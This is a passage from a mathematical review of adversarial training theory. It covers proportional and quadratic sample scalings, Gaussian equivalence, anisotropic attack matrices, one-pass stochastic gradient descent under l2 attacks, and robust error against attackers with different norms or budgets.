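The attack remains a low-dimensional problem if the network has a fixed number $k$ of hidden units. Let the units receive the signals $\langle w_j,x\rangle/\sqrt d$ for $j=1,\dots,k$. A perturbation with $\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$ can shift these $k$ signals to any point of the ellipsoid

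$$\bigl\{Q^{1/2}v:\ \|v\|_2\le\varepsilon\bigr\},\qquad Q_{jl}=\tfrac1d\langle w_j,w_l\rangle .$$

The inner maximisation is then over $k$ numbers instead of $d$, and it depends on the weights only through the $k\times k$ matrix $Q$. One could repeat the replica calculation with such matrices in place of $q$ and $P$. But the training problem is no longer convex, so the CGMT does not apply, and the inner maximum usually has to be found numerically.

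Saeed and Montanari cover one network of this kind without an attack. Its first layer is random, its last layer is fixed, and training adjusts the weights between them, which feed a fixed number of units. Saeed and Montanari prove that if there are more random features than examples, the training loss tends to zero for this network exactly when it does for the Gaussian equivalent.

None of the results in the table covers a network whose first layer learns and whose width grows with the data. In the random-features model of Hassani and Javanmard, the width grows but the first layer stays fixed. Analyses of networks that learn features during adversarial training, such as *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove which features the network strengthens but do not give the exact limit of its robust error.

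### Samples that grow at other rates

The proportional limit suits a linear model because learning $d$ weights takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. If $n$ grows faster than $d$, the errors should approach the values that the equations give for large $\alpha$, and if $n$ grows more slowly, the values for small $\alpha$.

With nonlinear features, it matters more how fast $n$ grows with the input dimension $d$. When $n$ is proportional to $d$, a random-features model can learn only the linear part of the labels, and the nonlinear part of each feature acts as noise. When $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, the model can also learn quadratic functions of the input. Some of these, such as $\langle v,x\rangle^2$, depend on a single direction and are not Gaussian even when $x$ is. This undermines the argument for replacing the nonlinear part of the features with independent Gaussian noise.

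*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) studies random features at this quadratic scaling. It replaces the usual equivalent model with one whose features are Gaussian only when certain components of the input are held fixed, and proves universality for that model.

Gaussian equivalence can still hold at this scale. Saeed and Montanari consider the neural tangent model, which linearises a two-layer network around its random starting weights. The number of hidden units is proportional to $d$, so the model has on the order of $d^2$ parameters, and $n$ is of the same order. They arrange the parameters in a matrix with one column per hidden unit and prove universality as long as no single direction dominates this matrix. If only one column is nonzero, the output can be a Gaussian variable multiplied by a function of another Gaussian variable, and this product need not be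 Gaussian.

These results concern clean data. Analyzing an attack also requires the limit of the gradient with respect to the input, which Hassani and Javanmard worked out only for the proportional case.

### Covariances and attack matrices

Tanner and colleagues assume that the feature variances and the strengths of attack and defence in each direction have a joint limiting distribution. Their theorem uses only the diagonal entries of the attack and defence matrices in the eigenbasis of the covariance matrix.

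That is enough only if the matrices share their eigenvectors. Take isotropic features, for which every basis is an eigenbasis, and a defence matrix with eigenvalues 0.2 and 1.8 in equal numbers. In its own eigenbasis the diagonal entries are 0.2 and 1.8, but if one rotates each pair of directions by 45 degrees, they all equal 1. Suppose that $\lambda+\hat V=1$ and $\hat P=1$. The average for $V$ is then

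$$\tfrac12\Bigl(\tfrac1{1.2}+\tfrac1{2.8}\Bigr)\approx0.595\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tfrac12=0.5 ,$$

depending on the basis, although the training problem is the same. The first value is correct. In general one has to replace the average by the trace

$$V=\frac1d\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl[\Sigma_x(\lambda I+\hat V\Sigma_x+\hat P\Sigma_\delta)^{-1}\bigr],$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix and $\Sigma_\delta$ the defence matrix. The off-diagonal entries matter because of the matrix inverse. This costs more computation but adds no unknowns.

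Assuming a limiting spectrum is partly a convenience. Where no useful limit exists, as with steep power laws, one can still put the actual eigenvalues at a given $d$ into the equations. Sabelli does this from the start, tracking each eigenvector separately and assuming only that the covariances are bounded. With two classes, he must also assume that their covariance matrices share eigenvectors.

### Training by one-pass gradient descent

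The equations for $m$, $q$ and $P$ describe the exact minimiser of the training objective. For a convex problem of moderate size, gradient descent on the whole training set gets close to it. Large models usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch and may stop well before the minimum.

Sabelli analyses the one-pass version, which uses each example once, under $\ell_2$ attacks. For regression, the score is $\langle w,x\rangle$ and the weights have bounded length. Each step moves the weights against the gradient of $\tfrac12(|y-\langle w,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$ at a new example, with step size $\gamma/d$. Time after $n$ steps is measured as $t=n/d$, the number of examples per weight. As $d$ grows, the errors follow the solution of a deterministic system of differential equations to within $d^{-a}$, for any $a<\tfrac12$,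 over a fixed period.

The attack turns training into ridge regression with settings that change along the way. Let $\Omega^2$ be the standard risk at time $t$, and let $\varrho=\|w\|_2/\Omega$. The effective learning rate and ridge penalty are

$$\gamma_{\rm eff}=\gamma\Bigl(1+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varrho\Bigr),\qquad \lambda_{\rm eff}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\varrho}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\varrho}.$$

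When the residuals are large compared with the weights, $\varrho$ is small and the penalty is strong. As the fit improves, the learning rate rises and the penalty falls.

For isotropic features, the system reduces to two equations, for the overlap $M=\langle w_\star,w\rangle$ and the squared length $Q=\|w\|_2^2$:

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=\gamma_{\rm eff}\bigl(\rho-(1+\lambda_{\rm eff})M\bigr),\qquad \frac{dQ}{dt}=2\gamma_{\rm eff}\bigl(M-(1+\lambda_{\rm eff})Q\bigr)+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{AR}.$$

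Here $\rho=\|w_\star\|_2^2$, and $\mathrm{AR}$ is the adversarial risk at the training budget. The last term comes from the randomness of individual examples. It increases the norm of the weights without improving their alignment with the teacher.

This term prevents a constant learning rate from reaching the best weights. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every residual is zero at the true weights, so the steps stop there. Under attack, almost every example has a positive loss even at the weights that minimise the adversarial risk, so the steps continue. The squared distance to those weights $w_{\rm adv}$ decreases, for isotropic features, only if

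$$\gamma<\frac{\langle w-w_{\rm adv},\nabla\mathrm{AR}(w)\rangle}{\mathrm{AR}(w)} .$$

The numerator vanishes at $w_{\rm adv}$ but the denominator does not, so the largest safe learning rate falls to zero. Sabelli concludes that no constant rate guarantees steady progress towards $w_{\rm adv}$, whereas noiseless least squares with isotropic features allows any constant rate below 2.

The table gives the stationary solution of the two equations for the earlier regression example, with $\rho=\sigma^2=1$ and a budget of 0.5 in training and testing.

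| Learning rate $\gamma$ | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.37 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 1.96 |
| 0.05 | 1.24 | 1.80 |
| tending to 0 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

No matter how many examples the algorithm sees, the highest rate leaves the weights with an adversarial risk above 2, which is the risk of predicting zero for every input. The last row is the best achievable adversarial risk, but a very small rate needs many more examples to reach it.

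Without label noise, the small-rate limit has two thresholds. For isotropic features, the algorithm recovers the true weights if $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and shrinks them to zero if $\varepsilon\ge\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$. In between it behaves like ridge regression with the penalty

$$\lambda_\star=\frac{\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}}{1-\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}} ,$$

which is 1 at $\varepsilon=1$, so the weights are half the true ones. With correlated features, the lower threshold shrinks if the teacher relies on directions of low variance, and even a weak attack then changes the solution.

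Sabelli also compares two learning-rate schedules. The Polyak step brings the weights as close as possible to $w_{\rm adv}$ at each moment, while exact line search reduces the adversarial risk as fast as possible. Both require information that a practitioner lacks. They perform similarly when the features have nearly equal variances. When the variances are very unequal, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule, but a strong attack reduces this difference because its ridge penalty makes the curvature more equal across directions.

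Vilucchio and colleagues argue that a regularised minimiser can stand in for the result of gradient descent, with the penalty taking the place of training time. This is reasonable for gradient descent on the whole training set, but it leaves out the extra error from noisy steps. In the table, that error raises the adversarial risk from 1.76 to 1.96 at a learning rate of only 0.2. An exact account of several noisy passes over the same examples would need to combine the two theories, because the weights would then depend on examples that are used again later.

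### An attacker with a known norm and budget

The equations fix the attack used in training, but the attacker may use a different one at test time. Tanner and colleagues already allow the test-time attack to have a different budget and shape. More generally, the scalar problem for each weight gives the distribution of the trained weights, from which one can calculate their size in any other dual norm.

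Under Gaussian inputs, an analyst who overestimates the attacker's budget by a factor of two overestimates the robust error by at most a factor of two. More generally, if the budget falls to a fraction $a$ of its original value, the robust error is at least $a$ times its original value. This is because the share of inputs within the attacker's reach of the boundary shrinks by at most that factor, and misclassified inputs farther from the boundary remain errors. Vilucchio and colleagues use a similar inequality to derive a lower bound on the error under consistent attacks.

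Training against several norms at once also fits the framework. If the attacker may use either an $\ell_2$ perturbation with budget $\varepsilon_2$ or an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation with budget $\varepsilon_\infty$, the worst case lowers the score $\langle w,x\rangle$ in the direction of an error by

$$\max\bigl(\varepsilon_2\|w\|_2,\ \varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\bigr).$$

This is again a norm of the weights, so the problem stays convex. The equations then need one statistic for each of the two norms.

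The closed form fails when the set of allowed perturbations depends on the input. Pixel values are bounded, so an attacker who has to produce a valid image can make a black pixel lighter but not darker. On handwritten digits, where most pixels are black, this rules out about half of the changes an unrestricted $\ell_\infty$ attacker would make to the background, so the dual norm overestimates the damage.
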